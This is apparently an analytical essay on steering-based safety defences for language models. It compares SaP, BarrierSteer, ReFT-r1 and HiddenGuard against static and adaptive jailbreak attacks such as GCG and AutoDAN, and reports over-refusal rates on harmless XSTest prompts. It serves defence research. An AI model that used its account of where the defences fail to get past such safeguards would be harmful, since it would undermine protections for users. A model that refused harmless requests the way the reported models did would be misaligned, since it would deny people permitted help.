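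The last two rows compare two ways of picking a direction from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large set of directions from unlabelled text. Other software then gives each direction a description. When Wu and colleagues picked the direction that best detected the concept instead of relying on the descriptions, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse.

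ReFT-r1 probably does better because it learns a single direction that is trained both to detect the concept and, when added to the hidden states, to make the model more likely to write the example texts. An ordinary probe is trained without running the edited model, so nothing in its training favours directions that affect the text.

One possible reason the difference in means steers better than the probe is that a good classifier uses some of its weights to cancel out noise. Suppose the first number in a state is concept + background and the second is background alone, where the background is something unrelated, such as the topic. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). Adding that direction raises the concept by 2 but also lowers the background by 1, which changes the topic. The background is about the same on average in texts with and without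 the concept, so the difference in means points along (1, 0), and adding it doesn't change the background. The probe's direction is therefore worse for steering in this example, even though the probe measures the concept correctly. AxBench doesn't test this explanation.

The ranking itself may not apply to safety. *AxBench* measures how well a method puts a concept into a text, whereas a safety method has to keep harm out. *AxBench* also adds the same direction at every token instead of computing the smallest edit that meets a constraint. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes part of the ranking, arguing that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

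Training on the output ensures some effect on the text, but not necessarily the right one. When Tran and colleagues trained ReFT-r1 for safety, it lowered the ASR on Gemma 2 9B from 19.5% to 12.3%, while SaP lowered it to 8.0%. On Qwen2 1.5B, ReFT-r1 reached a slightly lower ASR than SaP (4.2% against 5.4%), but the model then refused 77% of harmless XSTest prompts.

### More accurate classifiers that steer worse

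Chen and colleagues ran a similar comparison for safety. They trained SaP and an ordinary neural network classifier with the same number of parameters, and used both in the same steering procedure. The table shows each classifier's accuracy and the average ASR over eight static attacks, which are prepared without regard to the defence.

| Model | Accuracy: SaP | Accuracy: neural network | ASR: no steering | ASR: SaP | ASR: neural network |
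|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 91.2% | 97.3% | 7.0% | 0.05% | 5.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 90.8% | 92.9% | 50.2% | 1.7% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 84.0% | 87.6% | 18.5% | 0.8% | 5.9% |

The neural network was the more accurate classifier on all three models but was worse for steering. It didn't beat SaP on any static attack. For GCG on Llama 2 7B, steering with the neural network reduced the ASR only from 30% to 27.1%, while SaP reduced it to 0.4%. For AutoPrompt on Ministral 8B, steering with the neural network raised the ASR from 48.3% to 74.3%. It beat SaP only on an adaptive attack on Llama 2 7B, which succeeded 0% of the time against the neural network and 2% against SaP.

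Some of SaP's advantage may not be real. The steering settings may suit SaP better than they suit the neural network, and incoherent answers probably account for part of its low ASR on Ministral 8B. But it's hard to see how either could explain why a classifier with 97% accuracy had almost no effect on GCG.

Chen and colleagues conclude that steering needs a good geometric model of the hidden states, and they credit the polytope. Tran and colleagues conclude almost the opposite, that SaP falls short because its constraints are linear and that neural networks capture the boundary better. Their neural networks do steer well, so a flexible boundary doesn't prevent good steering. The two studies used different training losses and correction formulas, and I suspect these differences matter more than whether the boundary is flat or curved.

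Accuracy still matters. When Chen and colleagues increased the number of SaP's constraints from 1 to about 30, its classification accuracy and its defence both improved, although they measured the two on different datasets. A classifier that misses harmful states altogether can't steer them. Once it can detect them, however, its accuracy on ordinary states is a poor guide to how well it will steer.

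#### Refusing instead of steering

Chen and colleagues also used SaP's classifier without any steering. When the classifier flagged a state, the system replaced the next token with "Sorry". This method doesn't depend on premise 3, because it changes the text directly. On Ministral 8B, it reduced the average ASR to 0.2%, compared with 1.7% for steering.

Ministral 8B's score on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell from 63.4% to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The classifier evidently flagged a large share of harmless questions. With steering, the score was 63.3%.

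The same classifier flagged many states on MMLU and the steering procedure ran on them, but the answers hardly changed. That was lucky here because the flags were false alarms, but it also means that running the correction on a flagged state does not guarantee different text. The penalty SaP used for Ministral 8B may have been too weak to move some of these states, in which case neither the score nor the text changed much.

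### Stronger enforcement with the same result

If weak enforcement were the main reason SaP allows harmful answers, a larger penalty for violations should make those answers less frequent. Tran and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 9B by changing the penalty weight while keeping the learned constraints fixed.

| Penalty weight | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 8.17% | 8.00% | 8.08% | 8.42% | 8.50% |

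The differences are well within the variation between runs. Multiplying the penalty by 20 did nothing for the text.

The penalty on violations was probably strong enough at its lowest setting, so raising it would have made little difference to where the state ended up. This version of SaP measures the size of an edit as the average absolute change over all 3,584 entries of the state, so changing one entry by 1 adds only 1/3,584, or about 0.0003, to the loss. With a penalty weight of 1, the change lowers the total loss if it reduces the violation by more than 0.0003.

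If that's right, many of the remaining harmful answers passed SaP's constraints, either from the start or after correction. But Tran and colleagues report only the ASR, not how many states ended up inside the polytope. The 100 gradient steps may have failed to move some states inside it at any penalty weight. Tran and colleagues blame both the linear constraints and the difficulty of the optimisation.

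In Tran and colleagues' tests on Llama 2 7B, SaP did not lower the attack success rate, which was 6.9% with SaP and 6.1% without it. Chen and colleagues had reported nearly perfect results on the same model, but Tran and colleagues trained and tested on separate sets of harmful behaviours, which is a harder test.

### The same trigger with different edits

The most direct evidence on premise 3 comes from an experiment on Gemma 2 9B in which Tran and colleagues used the same trigger, BarrierSteer's learned classifier, for three kinds of edit. The edits were adding a fixed vector, removing the component along a fixed direction, and applying BarrierSteer's own correction.

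| Edit after the classifier flags a state | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 19.50% |
| Add a fixed vector | 18.17% |
| Remove a fixed direction | 12.50% |
| BarrierSteer's correction | 0.00% |

Every method used the same classifier, so detection can't explain the differences between them. The states it classified would still have diverged after the first edit, because each method leads to a different text. Without the trigger, adding the vector everywhere gave an ASR of 19.00% and removing the direction everywhere gave 13.61%. Using the classifier to time the edits helped these two methods a little, but their main weakness was the edit itself.

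The fixed vector is the average safe state minus the average unsafe state. Tran and colleagues added it at full length, which moves the average unsafe state exactly onto the average safe one. On any linear probe, the unsafe states would then have the same average score as the safe states had before. Yet the share of harmful answers barely changed. On Ministral 8B, where they added the vector without a trigger, the ASR was 51.3%, compared with 51.2% for the unprotected model.

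In the two-number example, an edit along this difference always changes the number that matters, but in a real model that evidently isn't enough. Individual states vary a lot around the average, so many of them may have stayed on the unsafe side. The later layers may also have restored what the edit removed, or the vector may have been too short. Joad and colleagues used a strength of 100 to steer Gemma 2 9B, although they may have scaled their vectors differently. Tran and colleagues tried only a strength of 1, so their experiment is a weak test of how well a fixed vector can work.

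BarrierSteer's result is good evidence that hidden-state edits can affect the text. Its correction also changes only the hidden state at layer 20, and the judge found no harmful answers to any of the nine static attacks. Tran and colleagues attribute this to the direction and size of the correction, which both depend on the current state.

However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the edit's direction from that of its size. A large enough edit in almost any direction can lower the ASR by making the text incoherent. An edit of the same size in a random direction, at the same tokens, would control for this. Such controls matter because the apparent effect of the harm direction on Llama 3.1 8B disappeared in a comparison with a random direction.

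With BarrierSteer on, Gemma 2 9B scored 71.9% on general knowledge and 73.7% on mathematics, compared with 71.9% and 74.2% without it. This rules out general damage to the model's output. But ordinary test questions probably trigger few corrections, so the scores are weak evidence of how the model answers attacks. Somebody would have to read those answers to see whether they are clear refusals, harmless advice or nonsense.

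#### The same barriers with different merging rules

In their experiment with 14 risk categories on Qwen2 1.5B, Tran and colleagues combined the barriers in three ways. The first used the log-sum-exp formula. The second found the smallest correction that met every barrier's condition. The third, called Top-2, considered only the two barriers that the state violated most.

| Merging rule | Neural network barriers | Linear barriers |
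|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp | 0.86% | 2.89% |
| All conditions at once | 1.82% | 8.87% |
| Top-2 | 10.60% | 12.44% |

In these results, the choice of edit mattered more than the choice of classifier. Without steering, 22.77% of answers were harmful. With the same neural networks, the share ranged from 0.86% to 10.60% depending on the rule used to compute the edit. The linear barriers with the best rule did much better than the neural networks with the worst one.

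Top-2 produced more than twice as many harmful answers as a single category's barrier, which left 4.74% of answers harmful on average. Top-2 should have caught more harm, because a system with all 14 barriers can flag a state for many more reasons than a system with one. Tran and colleagues suggest that ignoring the other constraints worsens results when there are many of them. That may be part of the reason, but a single barrier also ignores the other 13.

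The log-sum-exp rule did best, possibly only because its corrections were so large. But if 14 classifiers miss different things, an edit that improves all their scores is more likely to change something they all detect, which is plausibly harm.

#### Testing the premise directly

The results of these experiments don't include how often a corrected state ended up inside the learned safe set. BarrierSteer's corrections can leave a state outside the set, so although its ASR was zero, some answers may have become safe while some of their states still failed the classifier. SaP's 8% ASR may likewise include harmful answers whose states all passed.

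To test premise 3, researchers could take the answers in which the classifier flagged at least one state and the correction brought every flagged state back inside the set. The share of these answers that people judge unsafe is the conditional failure rate for corrected text. If it is much higher than the rate for answers that never needed correcting, the edits are improving the score more than the text. Any run of SaP or BarrierSteer already produces the data, since both methods compute the score at every token.

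## Why safe steps may not add up to a safe answer

Even if a classifier judges every step of an answer correctly and each correction changes the text as intended, the finished answer could still do harm. Harm depends on the whole text and its setting, while the usual constraint applies to one hidden state at a time. Small risks can build up over hundreds of tokens, and harmless parts can combine into dangerous advice. Words that are safe for one reader can be dangerous for another. The answer can also contain a factual error. Any of these would make premise 4, that safe steps make a safe whole, false.

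### Small risks over many tokens

If each token has a 0.1% chance of turning a safe answer unsafe, and the chances are independent, a 500-token answer stays safe with probability 0.999^500, or about 61%. The other 39% of answers turn unsafe. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general formula. A model that gets each step right with probability p has a probability s of completing

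H = ln(s)/ln(p)

steps without a mistake. For p = 0.999 and s = 0.5, H is about 693.

A constraint can therefore look strict at each step and still allow a lot of risk overall. Keeping the total risk below one in ten thousand over 500 tokens would require a risk per token of about one in five million. A limit on R(s), the risk for the finished text, would avoid this problem, but a constraint based on a classifier that only detects whether the text has just turned unsafe limits the risk per token.

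The 39% figure is unrealistic because tokens in the same answer are far from independent. If we know only that each token has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, the share of 500-token answers with at least one unsafe token could be anywhere from 0.1% to 50%. It is 0.1% if every token in those answers is unsafe, and 50% if no answer has more than one unsafe token. If each affected answer has a single run of 100 unsafe tokens, the share is 0.5%.

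Unsafe steps seem likely to cluster. A model that has refused in its first sentence will rarely then give instructions, and a model that has written three steps of a procedure will probably write the fourth. Sinha and colleagues found a similar effect in arithmetic. They gave models a list that assigned a number to each word and had them keep a running total as new words arrived. The more wrong totals the researchers planted in earlier turns, the further accuracy fell at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason before answering did not.

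If harm works the same way, one slip makes others more likely. A slip is then more likely to grow into a harmful passage, though the number of answers containing a slip stays the same. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) treats errors as adding up against a budget. It counts an error only once the model has committed to a meaning and can't get back to the intended one, so one odd word in a refusal would not count.

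*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of the risk lies in a few tokens where the model makes a real decision. The paper reports no new measurements. Concentrating the risk also makes little difference by itself. Fifty tokens with a 1% risk each give a combined risk of 39.5%, almost the same as 500 tokens with a 0.1% risk each. It would help if the number of decisions stopped growing as answers got longer, which is plausible when the model decides at the start whether to refuse.

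Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, reflects the average error per step. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) argues that it misses the errors that accumulate when a model continues from its own output. A classifier's accuracy per token has the same limitation, so it can't show whether a whole answer is safe.

#### Rising risk in long conversations

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) measured harm directly. They gave three open-weight models two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played the user and kept pressing for an answer, and the classifier Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply.

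At first, 85% to 100% of replies were safe. The share fell to 38% to 61% by the sixth reply and 15% to 44% by the 51st. If each reply had carried the same risk regardless of earlier replies, the share would have stayed the same.

Llama Guard generally rated more of the simulated user's messages safe as the conversation went on, so the latest message alone probably doesn't explain the decline. The model's own earlier concessions may have contributed. But a mild follow-up question can still serve a harmful aim. The experiment also used two requests and one automated judge, so it can't show how common the pattern is.

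The share of dialogues judged unsafe also depends on whether the judge labels each reply or the whole dialogue. In *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of AI companions, the judge gives one label to each whole dialogue of one, three, five or seven turns. The unsafe share then rises with length even if the risk per reply stays the same. If each reply had an independent 5% risk of being unsafe, about 30% of seven-reply dialogues would contain an unsafe reply.

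### Harmless parts that combine

Mei, Kabir and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Covertly Unsafe Text within Natural Language Systems*, gave an early account of harm that no single phrase reveals. They call a text covertly unsafe if following it would cause physical harm even though nothing in it is openly violent. Advice to pour water on a grease fire is an example. They attribute such texts to missing, incompatible or false information.

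In their example of incompatible information, running for an hour and taking salmeterol, an asthma drug, each raise the heart rate temporarily. An answer could reasonably mention either as a way to raise it, but doing both at once could be dangerous. A classifier has to connect the two suggestions to detect the problem.

Steps that are unsafe only in combination can also be several turns apart. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) presents 195 everyday conversations with photographs, in which the user's aim is always harmless. In one, the user prepares raw chicken on a cutting board and later wants to slice tomatoes on the same board, which now looks empty. The risk in the last message is clear only in light of the earlier turn about the chicken.

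The 16 models handled between 2.9% (Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct) and 92.7% (Claude Opus 5.5) of conversations safely. Claude Opus 5.5 was also the judge and may have favoured its own answers, although 89.7% of its safety decisions matched a manual check of 300 conversations. Putting all the user's messages into one request lowered the average safety rate by only 1.2 percentage points, so spreading the facts over several turns was not the main difficulty.

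*MTMCS-Bench* (2026) contains matched pairs of conversations about an image. In some pairs, the first two user messages are identical, and the user's aim in the third is harmful in one conversation and harmless in the other. Deng and colleagues describe other pairs in which the user's earlier intent differs but the later requests are the same. Checking only the last message can't give the right result for both conversations in this second kind of pair, and a model that refuses everything fails on the harmless conversations.

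### The same words for different readers

Some advice endangers only certain people. Mei, Kabir and colleagues give the example of recommending almond milk to someone with a tree nut allergy. If the user hasn't mentioned the allergy, their prompt may be identical to one from a user without it. The hidden states are then the same for both users, so no classifier that reads those states can tell the users apart.

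In that case, R(s) has to average over everyone who might be reading. If one reader in 100 has the allergy, recommending almond milk carries a 1% risk. With a tolerance of one in ten thousand, the ideal safe set would have to exclude every state that leads to the recommendation, which would make the answer worse for the other 99 readers. Changing the answer to mention the nuts or ask about allergies would serve everyone better than refining the boundary of the safe set.

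Models may also fail to use what they know about the reader. In *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?*, Kim and colleagues (2025) paired 1,507 instructions with user profiles that make them risky, such as a pregnant user's request to order beer. On average, 18 models refused 18.6% of these requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at 63.8%, while three versions of Llama Guard scored between 4.4% and 5.8%.

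The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. In and colleagues also count only a refusal as safe, so a helpful answer with a suitable warning counts as unsafe. Many people might disagree with some of their labels, such as treating tips on starting a fire as harmful when the user has a criminal record for arson, particularly if the user is going camping.

Knowing more about a user can make a model less safe. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes how stored personal details can lead a model to mistake a harmful request for a legitimate one.

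### Harm that the model does not recognise

A model can also give harmful advice by mistake. Mei, Kabir and colleagues cite the advice to hold down a person having a seizure, which makes injury more likely. If a model has learned this as ordinary first aid, it may produce the advice the same way it produces correct advice, and its hidden states may contain no sign of harm.

This differs from a jailbreak, where the harmfulness signal can remain even though the model complies. A classifier could still learn from expert labels that this particular advice is dangerous, but that information would come from the labels, and the classifier would need examples close enough to each mistake. An LLM judge that makes the same mistake could not supply such labels.

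A probe might detect some factual errors from a model's hidden states. These might represent the right fact even when the model writes the wrong one, or they might reflect uncertainty. Neither signal would be present if the model were confidently mistaken. In the chicken example, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking treated the empty board as clean. If its hidden states also represented the board as clean, a probe would have found no sign of contamination in them.

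### Harmless requests with alarming words

Alarming parts can also make up a harmless whole. "Kill" is a violent word, but killing a Python process only means stopping a program. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, built their benchmark to find models that refuse such requests. It has 250 safe questions, 25 for each of ten types:

- words with a second, harmless meaning
- figures of speech, such as killing time
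- harmless targets, such as weeds in a garden
- safe contexts, such as a video game
- definitions of alarming terms
- real discrimination against nonsensical groups
- nonsensical discrimination against real groups
- historical events
- public information about public figures or places
- private details of fictional characters

Röttger and colleagues also made 200 unsafe questions by changing the safe ones as little as possible, for example by replacing the Python process with a person. There are fewer unsafe questions than the 250 safe ones because, in the discrimination and privacy types, each unsafe question is paired with two safe ones. Without the unsafe questions, a model that answers everything would get a perfect score.

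Röttger and colleagues labelled each response by hand as full compliance, partial refusal or full refusal. In 2023, Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) fully refused 38% of the safe questions. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions with a safe context, including one about killing someone in the game *Call of Duty*. The researchers blame "lexical overfitting", meaning that the model is too sensitive to particular words.

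Every XSTest question is a single sentence, so the words that make it harmless are always close to the alarming one. The benchmark doesn't show whether a system can use context from several turns earlier. It also tests how a system treats requests, and a classifier that checks every generated token has many more chances to raise a false alarm. If each harmless token has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged, the classifier will interrupt 39% of harmless 500-token answers. This figure would be lower if false alarms clustered in the same answers, just as clustering lowers the figure for harm.

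### Reading the whole text from the latest state

The theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that, in an unedited model, one late hidden state identifies the whole preceding text. If so, a probe could in principle detect from that state that harmless parts have combined into a harmful answer.

Deng and colleagues provide evidence that some models use this information. In each of 60 conversations, they changed one fact in an earlier message and kept the final request, the images and the model's earlier replies the same. In one conversation, a garage has a clearance of 2.10 metres, and the user's vehicle is either 2.26 or 2.00 metres tall. The table shows how often each model advised the user to go ahead.

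| Model | Risk present | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.2% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.7% | 71.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.2% | 84.4% |

Only the earlier fact changed, so the change must have affected the models' internal computation. But Deng and colleagues didn't examine hidden states, so their result doesn't show that a small probe could find the fact in one vector at one layer. Matched conversations like these would be good training data for such a probe, because the two versions contain nearly the same words.

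Detecting a dangerous combination only at a late hidden state need not be a serious problem. If the harm requires both parts, stopping the second is enough, even if the user has already read the first. For example, a model that has suggested an hour's run can still leave out the salmeterol.

A probe on a late state could therefore help with risk that accumulates or comes from combining parts. It could help with differences between readers only if the conversation contains information about who is reading. It can't be expected to correct a false claim to which the model assigns high confidence.

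### Pooling scores over a conversation

Salmani and Lewis suggest that safeguards could add up risk across turns, though they don't test this. A running total would help against a persistent user. For example, ten messages that each score 0.3 would all pass a per-message limit of 0.5, but their total would be 3.

A total also grows as a harmless conversation gets longer. For example, 200 messages that score 0.02 each add up to 4. Averaging removes this effect, but one dangerous message among 99 harmless ones may barely raise the average. A system could instead add up only recent scores, but the total would then leave out the raw chicken if it came up too long ago.

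Some combinations are impossible to detect by adding fixed scores, however well one chooses them. Suppose that Ann is allergic to nuts and Ben to shellfish, and that the menu has a nut cake and a prawn curry. The cake is dangerous for Ann and the curry for Ben, but the other two pairings are safe. Give each guest and each dish a score, and flag a pairing if its total exceeds a limit L. To flag both dangerous pairings, we need

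Ann + cake > L

Ben + curry > L

so the four scores must add up to more than 2L. To pass both safe pairings, we need

Ann + curry ≤ L

Ben + cake ≤ L

so the same four scores must add up to at most 2L, which is a contradiction.

Scores based on hidden states are not fixed in this way, because the state for "cake" can reflect that Ann is the guest. When it does, the hidden state has already combined the two facts, so pooling adds little. Pooling is most useful for repeated weak signs of the same aim. A classifier that receives all the hidden states together, instead of one score from each, could learn the pairings, but it would be larger and would need whole conversations as training data.

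### Redacting individual tokens

*HiddenGuard* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines a check on the context with a check on each token. A component called the activator computes one score from the model's representation of the text at layer 30. If this score exceeds a threshold, a second component, the router, scores individual tokens, and the system replaces any token that scores too high with a redaction mark. The answer can therefore keep its harmless parts. Like SaP's switch to "Sorry", the method doesn't rely on premise 3.

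Mei, Liu and colleagues themselves argue that scores for separate tokens can't capture harm that arises from the tokens in combination, though they state this as a formula without proving it. The claim is correct for fixed scores, as the dinner example shows, but too strong for hidden states that already contain the context.

HiddenGuard was trained on about 4,000 harmful texts, in which GPT-4o had marked the harmful passages, and an equal number of harmless ones. On three models, the activator was at least 99.97% accurate. The router's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.90 to 0.96 when redacting 90% of a harmful passage counted as success. When the whole passage had to be redacted, the reported F1 scores were 0.85 to 0.88, although the precision and recall given for Mistral 7B imply 0.90 instead of 0.85. On Llama 3 8B, HiddenGuard reduced the success rate of GCG attacks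 from 40.0% to 0.9%.

These are good results for harm that lies in particular words, such as one ingredient in a list. The heart-rate example is harder, because neither suggestion is harmful by itself and removing either one would make the answer safe. The activator would first have to detect the combination, so HiddenGuard depends here on the same ability of a hidden state to summarise the text. The router also can't identify the reader or correct the model's false beliefs. The training data included XSTest, so it isn't an independent test of HiddenGuard's false alarms.

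The router's formula uses tokens on both sides of the one it scores, but a system that prints each token immediately doesn't yet have the later ones. The published procedure for generation scores only the current token.

Redaction also hides the harmful token from the user but not from the model. The system adds the original token to the context before generating the next one, so the model continues from the harmful text it has already written. If that text has the same effect as the planted mistakes in the arithmetic experiment, each redacted passage makes another harmful passage more likely, and the router has to detect every one.

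## Results on fixed tests and under adaptive attack

An attack success rate (ASR) is an average over the prompts in a test. A statistical bound extends that average to new prompts of the same kind. A worst-case guarantee is much stronger because it covers every prompt anyone could send. Premise 5, that safety survives a search for exceptions, requires something close to a worst-case guarantee.

### What no failures in 80 cases shows

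Suppose a defence has a true failure rate p. The chance that it gets through 80 independent test cases without a failure is (1 − p)^80. Setting this chance to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 3.7%

A result with no failures rules out true rates above 3.7% at 95% confidence, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. A rate of 3.7% is still possible. Ruling out a rate above one in ten thousand would take about 30,000 cases without a failure.

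Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer with nine static attacks on 80 HarmBench behaviours that they had kept out of the training data. On Gemma 2 9B, the judge found no harmful answers to the test prompts in any run.

With one prompt for each behaviour and attack, a single run has 720 answers. It may have more, because some of the published rates, such as 4.50%, aren't multiples of 1.25% and so can't come from 80 cases. Treating all 720 answers as independent would give a bound of 0.4%, but nine prompts that ask for the same thing are not independent, because a classifier that recognises a request under one attack will probably recognise it under others. Repeating the test with newly trained barrier functions doesn't add new behaviours either. Counting behaviours is safer, and gives a bound of 3.7% on the share of similar behaviours for which at least one of the nine attacks works.

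This bound applies only to behaviours like those in HarmBench, to these nine attacks, and to outputs the HarmBench classifier would label harmful. It does not cover long conversations.

Even if only 0.1% of prompts get past a defense, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. An attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer attempts.

### The strongest attack on each request

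Averaging over attacks also hides the strongest one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences for image classifiers, recommends running many attacks and scoring each input by the attack that works best on it. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 10 of 80 behaviours. Their average ASR is 12.5%, but if they succeed on different behaviours, an attacker who tries both will succeed on 25%.

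On the unprotected Gemma 2 9B, the nine static attacks had an average ASR of 19.5%. AutoDAN, an automated method for writing jailbreak prompts, had an ASR of 62.5% by itself, so an attacker free to choose among the nine would succeed on at least that share of behaviours. With SaP, the reported average was 8.0%, while AutoDAN still succeeded 27.1% of the time. (The nine separate rates for SaP actually average about 10%, so one of the published figures is probably wrong.)

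Chen and colleagues' own results for SaP show how much an average can hide. They report an average over nine attacks, of which eight were static and one was adaptive. On Qwen2 1.5B, this average fell from 27.6% to 11.8%, which looks like a moderate improvement against everything. But the ASR for the eight static attacks fell from 18.5% to 0.8%. For both averages to be right, the adaptive attack must have succeeded almost every time, with or without SaP:

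9 × 11.81 − 8 × 0.8 ≈ 100

SaP did much better on the other two models. By the same calculation, it lowered the adaptive ASR from about 60% to 2% on Llama 2 7B and from about 100% to 16% on Ministral 8B.

### Attacks on the defended model

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is complete, by an attacker who knows how it works. A static attack may fail because the defence detected the harm, or because the model no longer behaves exactly as it did when the attacker searched for the prompt.

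Tran and colleagues compared SaP with Self-Reminder, a defence that only adds sentences to the prompt telling the model to be responsible and avoid harmful content. On Ministral 8B, Self-Reminder lowered the static ASR from 51.2% to 20.3%, slightly below SaP's 23.9%. But the adaptive attack succeeded 74% of the time both with and without the reminder.

For the adaptive attack, they ran a published method by Andriushchenko and colleagues against each defended model. The table shows the results for constraint methods on all four models.

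| Model | Static ASR: undefended | Static ASR: SaP | Static ASR: BarrierSteer | Adaptive ASR: undefended | Adaptive ASR: SaP | Adaptive ASR: BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.50% | 8.00% | 0.00% | 70.0% | 67.3% | 53.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 51.19% | 23.91% | 0.83% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 19.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.06% | 6.88% | 1.28% | 72.0% | 76.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.89% | 5.35% | 0.66% | 62.0% | 63.3% | 24.8% |

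SaP reduced the static ASR on three models, but the adaptive ASR stayed within four percentage points of the undefended rate on every model. These results are much worse than those Chen and colleagues reported for Llama 2 and Ministral, though the behaviours tested here were not in SaP's training data.

BarrierSteer did much better than SaP, and its best result was on Llama 2 7B. There it reduced the adaptive ASR from 72% to 1.6%, while the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused rose only from 41.6% to 43.4%. Self-Reminder achieved a similarly low ASR of 2%, but the model then refused 68% of the harmless prompts, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 20.9% to 9.6%.

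On Ministral and Qwen2, BarrierSteer prevented most of the attacks that had worked before, but roughly a fifth to a quarter of attempts still succeeded. On Gemma, the ASR was zero across nine static attacks but 53% under adaptive attack, with a standard deviation of 23 points between runs.

#### How many cases the adaptive test used

Tran and colleagues don't state the number of adaptive test cases, but the scores suggest 50. They ran the undefended models and three of the defences once each, which gives 16 adaptive scores across the four models. All 16 are even, as they would be with 50 cases worth two percentage points each. With 100 cases, the chance of getting only even scores would be about 1 in 65,000.

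Gemma's average of 53% doesn't quite fit five runs of 50 cases, because it would require 132.5 successes in 250 attempts. That test may have used a different number of runs.

With 50 cases, an observed ASR of 70% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to 82%, so the small differences between SaP and the undefended models are very weak evidence of a real difference. BarrierSteer's 1.6% on Llama 2 fits one success in each of four runs and none in the fifth. A single success in 50 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%, so the 1.6% is imprecise, but the fall from 72% is far too large to be chance.

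### The strength behind the main results

Tran and colleagues write that they used a steering strength of α = 0.01 for the main results. According to their appendix, however, only the Qwen2 figures come from that setting. The figures for Gemma, Ministral and Llama 2 match the results for α = 0.1. The choice matters a lot for the adaptive ASR:

| Model | Undefended | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
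| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0% | 73.0% | 53.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 74.0% | 61.3% | 19.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 72.0% | 18.7% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 62.0% | 24.8% | 12.7% |

At the stated setting, the attack on Gemma succeeded slightly more often than without a defence. The static attack success rate on Ministral would also have been 8.6% instead of 0.8%.

A developer would tune a defence before releasing it, so using different strengths for different models is reasonable. But picking the best of several noisy results makes a method look better than it is. On Gemma, Tran and colleagues tried seven strengths, and the adaptive ASR ranged from 53% to 73%. The other six averaged about 67%, so the 53% in the main table may be partly luck.

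Two tables in the appendix also show how large the noise is. For Gemma with α = 0.2 and the same smoothing parameter, the adaptive ASR is 64% in one and 54% in the other. Tran and colleagues don't explain how they chose the strengths in the main table. Choosing them on one set of behaviours and reporting results on another would remove doubt about that choice.

### What stronger steering costs

A user can change α without retraining, so in principle a weak defence is easy to strengthen. Using Qwen2 1.5B, Tran and colleagues measured how changing α affected attacks, refusals of harmless XSTest prompts and scores on two tests of ability.

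| α | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 23.9% | 62.0% | 27.6% | 55.7% | 24.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 56.8% | 28.0% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 24.8% | 29.4% | 55.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 12.7% | 60.1% | 50.2% | 12.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.0% | 4.7% | 66.5% | 45.9% | 11.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 69.7% | 43.6% | 10.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 9.3% | 74.1% | 40.5% | 9.3% |
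| 1.0 | 0.0% | 2.7% | 76.9% | 37.8% | 7.3% |

At strength α = 0.001, the adaptive attack still worked 57% of the time, nearly as often as on the undefended model. The static ASR is below 1% at every strength, so anyone who looked only at static attacks would conclude that α = 0.001 was enough.

Increasing α from 0.01 to 1 lowered the adaptive ASR from 24.8% to 2.7%. It also raised the share of harmless prompts refused from 29% to 77% and lowered the MMLU score from 55.7% to 37.8%. Most of the protection at high α may therefore come from the model refusing most prompts, including harmless ones, and losing much of its ability.

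The best compromise in this table is probably α = 0.01, the value that Tran and colleagues recommend. It more than halves the adaptive ASR and barely changes refusals or MMLU. The GSM8K score falls by nearly half, but it falls just as far at α = 0.001. GSM8K scores were also between 12% and 14% for SaP and for steering with a fixed direction, which are very different methods. So the loss may come from something in the shared test setup rather than from BarrierSteer's corrections.

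Stronger steering had different effects on other models. On Llama 2, raising the strength from 0.01 to 0.1 had no measurable downside. On Ministral, raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 increased the share of harmless prompts refused from 21% to 68% and lowered GSM8K accuracy from 63% to 10%, although these results varied widely between runs.

On Gemma, raising the correction strength from 0.2 to 1 left the adaptive ASR between 64% and 69%, while MMLU fell from 71% to 65%. The classifier may never have flagged these attacks, in which case a stronger correction couldn't help. The conditional failure rate for these attacks would help check this, but Tran and colleagues don't report it.

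### The limits of one adaptive attack

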